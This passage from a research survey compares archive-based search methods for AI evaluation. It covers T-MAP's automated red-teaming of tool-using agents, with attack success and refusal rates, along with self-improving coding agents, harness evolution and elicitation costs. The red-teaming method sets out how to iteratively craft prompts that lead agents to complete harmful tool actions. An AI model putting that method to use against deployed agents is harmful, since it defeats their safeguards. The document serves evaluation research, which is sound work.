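3. Give these notes to the mutator, along with a record of which tool calls have worked in earlier runs, and have it write a new prompt for the destination.
4. Run the agent on the new prompt and have a judge assign a level. A higher level wins the cell. If the levels are equal, the judge compares the two runs.
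5. Add the new run's tool calls to the record.

The record lists pairs of consecutive tool calls, how often each pair succeeded or failed, and why. Suppose searching for a file and then reading it has worked 18 times out of 20, while reading a file and then overwriting it has failed 9 times out of 10 because the agent lacks permission. The mutator can use this record to avoid plans that the tools will block. A search that used only the agent's final message might attribute the failures to the wording.

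### Results with 300 prompts

The main experiment covered five tool environments: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. The target was GPT-5-mini, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the prompts, analyzed the runs and judged them. Each method had 300 prompts per environment, except for a baseline that stopped after one prompt per cell. "Repeated attempts" wrote a new prompt each time without using earlier ones. "Refinement" rewrote a cell's prompt using feedback from that cell's run. "Standard evolution" adapted prompts from other cells, as Rainbow Teaming does, but did not analyze the runs.

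| Method | Refused | Realized | Realized, mean of three runs | Distinct successful action sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per cell | 87.8% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.2 |
| Repeated attempts | 63.1% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 6.0 |
| Refinement | 50.3% | 15.6% | 14.6% | 9.2 |
| Standard evolution | 23.1% | 32.5% | 22.4% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 12.5% | 57.8% | 54.8% | 21.8 |

All figures are averages over the five environments. The percentages are shares of the 64 final elites, so in the main experiment, refinement ended with about 10 harmful cells, standard evolution with 21, and T-MAP with 37.

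A test that only checked for refusals would have missed most of the difference between standard evolution and T-MAP. The agent went along with 77 percent of the prompts from standard evolution and 88 percent of those from T-MAP, but with standard evolution there were many more cells in which it tried to do something harmful and failed or stopped partway.

The repeated runs weaken the case for the archive alone. Standard evolution's lead over refinement shrank from 17 percentage points in the main experiment to 8 in the three-run averages. In the browser environment, refinement did better, with 6.2 percent realized compared with 1.6 percent for standard evolution. Standard evolution's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points in the file system.

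The gains look different when the four methods that used all 300 prompts are arranged by the information they had.

| | No feedback from runs | Feedback from runs |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts from other cells | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Prompts from other cells | 22.4% | 54.8% |

Feedback alone added about 4 percentage points to repeated attempts, and prompts from other cells alone added about 12. If the two effects added up, a method with both would reach about 27 percent, but T-MAP reached 55. A prompt from another cell seems to be much more useful when the mutator is also told why it worked. The comparison doesn't fully isolate this effect, because T-MAP also has a record of tool calls, which refinement lacks. In a separate test, removing that record lowered the realization rate from 58 to 46 percent, and removing the notes on successes and failures lowered it to 50 percent.

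T-MAP found about 22 distinct successful sequences of tool calls but had 37 harmful cells, so at least 15 of those cells must have repeated a sequence from another cell. Counting sequences is only a rough measure of variety, because adding a harmless call makes a sequence count as new, and two different attacks, such as sending a fraudulent message and leaking a secret, could use the same two calls and count as one. In a harder test, the agent had tools from several environments at once. About 46 percent of the distinct sequences T-MAP found there used tools from more than one environment, compared with 14 to 23 percent for the other methods.

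### What the agent experiment leaves open

None of the baselines was a full single-objective optimizer, because each had to spread its prompts over the same 64 cells. Refinement is the closest to PAIR, but it averaged fewer than five prompts per cell, while PAIR can use up to 90 on one objective. The experiment therefore supports sharing prompts between cells when very few prompts can be tried per cell. An optimizer that used all 300 prompts on one harmful goal might reach that goal more reliably.

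The results can't show which method finds the worst single action either, because every method except the one-attempt baseline reached the top level in all five environments.

The choice of mutator can matter more than the choice of search. In the code environment, T-MAP realized 56 percent of its attacks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the mutator, 33 percent with Qwen3.5-397B and 19 percent with Gemma-4-31B. Standard evolution with DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 33 percent there over three runs. According to *T-MAP*, weaker models wrote poorer prompts and analyses, and models with stronger safety training more often refused to write attacks. A nearly empty map may therefore mean that the target is safe or that the mutator often refused to write attacks.

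The judge's levels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators on 96 runs, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The judge was stricter at the top level. Of the runs that the annotators considered realized, it rated 30 percent as only weak successes. But all 96 runs came from T-MAP, so the check can't show whether the judge treated the other methods' runs the same way.

### The cost of long runs

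The limit of 300 prompts does not count the calls T-MAP makes to learn from each run. For every new prompt, it makes two calls to analyze earlier runs and one to update the record, on top of the mutator and judge calls that standard evolution also needs. The team put T-MAP's total cost, including these calls, at $3.85 to $13.67 per environment, but gave no costs for the other methods.

The token counts and prices imply that the agent's runs made up about 60 to 73 percent of T-MAP's total cost. If those runs cost the same under both methods, T-MAP would cost at most about 1.7 times as much as standard evolution, even if standard evolution's other calls were free. T-MAP realized 2.4 times as many attacks in the three-run averages. The true cost ratio could be higher, because standard evolution drew more refusals, which are short and therefore cheaper.

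The length of a run varies greatly with the agent's tools. The agent read about 75,000 tokens per run in the file system and about 5,500 in the code environment. The cost of a search also depends on the target's price. For the same search in the code environment, running the target cost $1.47 with GPT-OSS-120B, a small open model, and $20.51 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Difficult tasks cost far more. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, estimated that running one agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that check the solution, cost $350. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. That is almost $6 per task, more than 150 times the cost of an evaluation in T-MAP's most expensive single environment. At that price, a map of 64 cells with ten tasks per cell and five attempts per task would cost about $18,700, not including any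 search for better ways to do the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the amount of testing by doing it in stages. They first gave each new agent ten tasks, and only agents that could still edit code got another 50. About half of the 80 agents passed, so these two stages took about 2,850 task runs instead of 4,800. The best agents then got 140 more tasks. The same approach would suit a hazard search in which most candidates fail early, but it would drop a candidate that does badly on the easy tasks and well on the hard ones.

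### Why a map of harmful actions does not measure ability

A realized attack shows that an agent did not refuse a harmful action and was able to complete it, but the action may have taken little skill. T-MAP instructs its mutator to prefer plans of one to four steps, because longer plans are more likely to fail. This makes sense for finding failures of refusal, but the resulting map gives little evidence about whether the agent could carry out a long and difficult operation.

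Cells without a realized attack reveal even less, because the agent may only have refused or lacked a permission.

A capability map would have a type of task in each cell, and the fitness would be the highest success rate anyone could get from the model. Each cell therefore needs serious effort. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult task once in 20 tries. Five tries will all fail 77 percent of the time, so a map of 64 such tasks would show about 50 as beyond the model. More tries help, and so do better instructions, tools and software, which raise the chance of success on each try. Testers call this work *elicitation*.

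Building such a map involves searching for tasks that reveal what the model can do and for the setup that helps it do them best. Researchers have tried archives for both searches.

### Searching for tasks

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one language model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new one as a short program, with instructions and a way to score the answer. It can revise the task after seeing how the subject does. GPT-4o then compares the task with its five nearest neighbors in the archive and keeps it only if it is "interestingly new". The archive includes tasks the subject fails as well as tasks it solves.

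With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, which a clustering program sorted into 25 groups. The experiment cost about $450, or 34 cents per task kept. According to the automatic scores, GPT-4o passed all 41 tasks on legal texts but only 55 percent of those in advanced mathematics.

Participants in an online survey considered 92 percent of the tasks clear and valid. Overall, the automatic scores agreed well with participants' judgments of which answers succeeded, with an F1 score of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement). But agreement was lower on tasks that people rated as very difficult. The success rate judged by participants fell steeply as tasks got harder, while the automatic success rate hardly changed. The automatic scores are therefore least reliable for difficult tasks, which matter most in a test of dangerous skills.

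One success that Lu and colleagues highlight illustrates the problem. GPT-4o was given three views of a solid object and had to describe it. Taken literally, the front view is seven units tall and the side view is five, so no object fits both. GPT-4o described a pyramid anyway, and the answer counted as a success.

The number of capabilities found also depends on which model acts as the scientist. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and GPT-4o still the subject, the search kept 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, many of them unusual combinations of fields such as quantum physics and linguistics. With GPT-4o as the scientist, about 20 percent of the proposed tasks were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search had not run out of tasks, and nobody knows how many remained.

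Lu and colleagues did not try hard to get the subject model's best performance. They asked it to reason before answering and gave it five attempts at each task, counting the task as solved if at least three succeeded. The model had no tools, and each task took a single exchange. All the models date from 2024, and the tasks were ordinary. The method could suggest skills that a tester had not thought to check, but a failure recorded in its archive is weak evidence that a model lacks the skill.

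### Searching for better agents

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* instead searches for the setup around a language model, which stays fixed. It starts with a simple coding agent, which examines its own failures and edits its own code to produce a new agent. The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, rather than only the best one in each cell, so weaker agents remain available as starting points for new ones.

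The search chooses parents by score and by how little it has explored them. If an agent solves a share a of the tasks and has n working children, its weight is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30 percent of the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

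Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with two others. The table shows the best agent's score on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| Choice of parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| No search (starting agent) | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Any agent in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

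The row for "always the best agent so far" is the closest to a single-objective optimizer, and the archive scored 10 points higher than it on SWE-bench and 8 points higher on Polyglot. This may be because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that always continued from the best agent so far would probably have abandoned that line.

But the budgets may not have matched. The SWE-bench run with the full archive cost about $22,000, and the run that always used the latest agent cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues don't give a cost for the run that always used the best agent. They repeated only the full method, and only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The other results come from single runs, which could be unusually good or bad.

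Picking the best of many agents also inflates its score. The Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks that the search itself used. On the full benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7 percent of tasks instead of 38.0 percent, while the starting agent's score hardly changed.

The change of setup matters for capability tests even without the archive comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in the starting agent and 59.5 percent in the evolved agent, so a tester who used only the starting agent would have greatly underestimated the model. The agent evolved on Polyglot, however, raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent, so a good setup for one model may do little for another.

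The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later variant, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search with a measure for a *clade*, meaning an agent and its descendants. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the method to agents that can also rewrite the procedure for improving themselves, and again includes a version without an archive as a control.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (July 2026) comes closer to MAP-Elites. A *harness* is everything around the model, including its instructions, reference material, settings and the program that runs it. A stronger model diagnoses why the agent fails and proposes changes to the harness. The archive sorts these changes by the part of the harness they alter and the kind of failure they address, and keeps one elite per cell. The search always builds on the best harness so far, but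 can add elites from other cells to it.

On one set of web research tasks, the model sometimes used up its budget on reasoning and returned nothing, and sometimes gave an answer without checking it. Separate fixes raised its score on the training tasks by 6.1 and 9.8 points. Together, they raised its score from 16.9 to 30.8 percent on tasks the search had not used.

The team used such held-out tasks in all seven areas they tested and scored the chosen harness on them once. This protects better against choosing a harness that scored well by luck than the *Darwin Gödel Machine*'s method did. The harness gained 9 to 15.5 points in six areas. In the seventh, the gain of 5.1 points on 26 tasks was too uncertain to count. The harness also raised the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in three attempts, so it did more than make the model more consistent.

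In four of the six areas, the winning harness combined changes from different cells. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* presents this as a sign that the archive was useful, but its main experiments don't include a search without an archive for comparison. A simple optimizer could also have tried combining two successful changes. In the web research example, only one of the three combinations tried in the first round beat its better component.

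### Dangerous capabilities

The studies of agent design used ordinary tasks such as programming, mathematics and web research, and Lu and colleagues did not target dangerous skills. *T-MAP* measured harmful actions rather than the limits of an agent's ability. None of these studies compares quality-diversity search and single-objective optimization with the same budget on a test of dangerous capability, such as a simulated break-in.

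The *Darwin Gödel Machine* gives some reason to expect an archive to help, because a long break-in, like a difficult software task, may require an approach that does worse at first. But if the model refuses a dangerous task, every harness scores zero, so the tester would probably need a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

A fair comparison would give both searches the same model, the same number of agent runs and the same limit on other calls. The optimizer should be free to restart and to combine successful changes, since otherwise the archive could win merely because the optimizer was weak. The tester would then take each search's best setup for every type of task and run it many times on tasks that were not used in either search. At the SWE-bench price of almost $6 per run, 20 runs for each of 64 types of task would cost about $7,500 per search for the final test alone.
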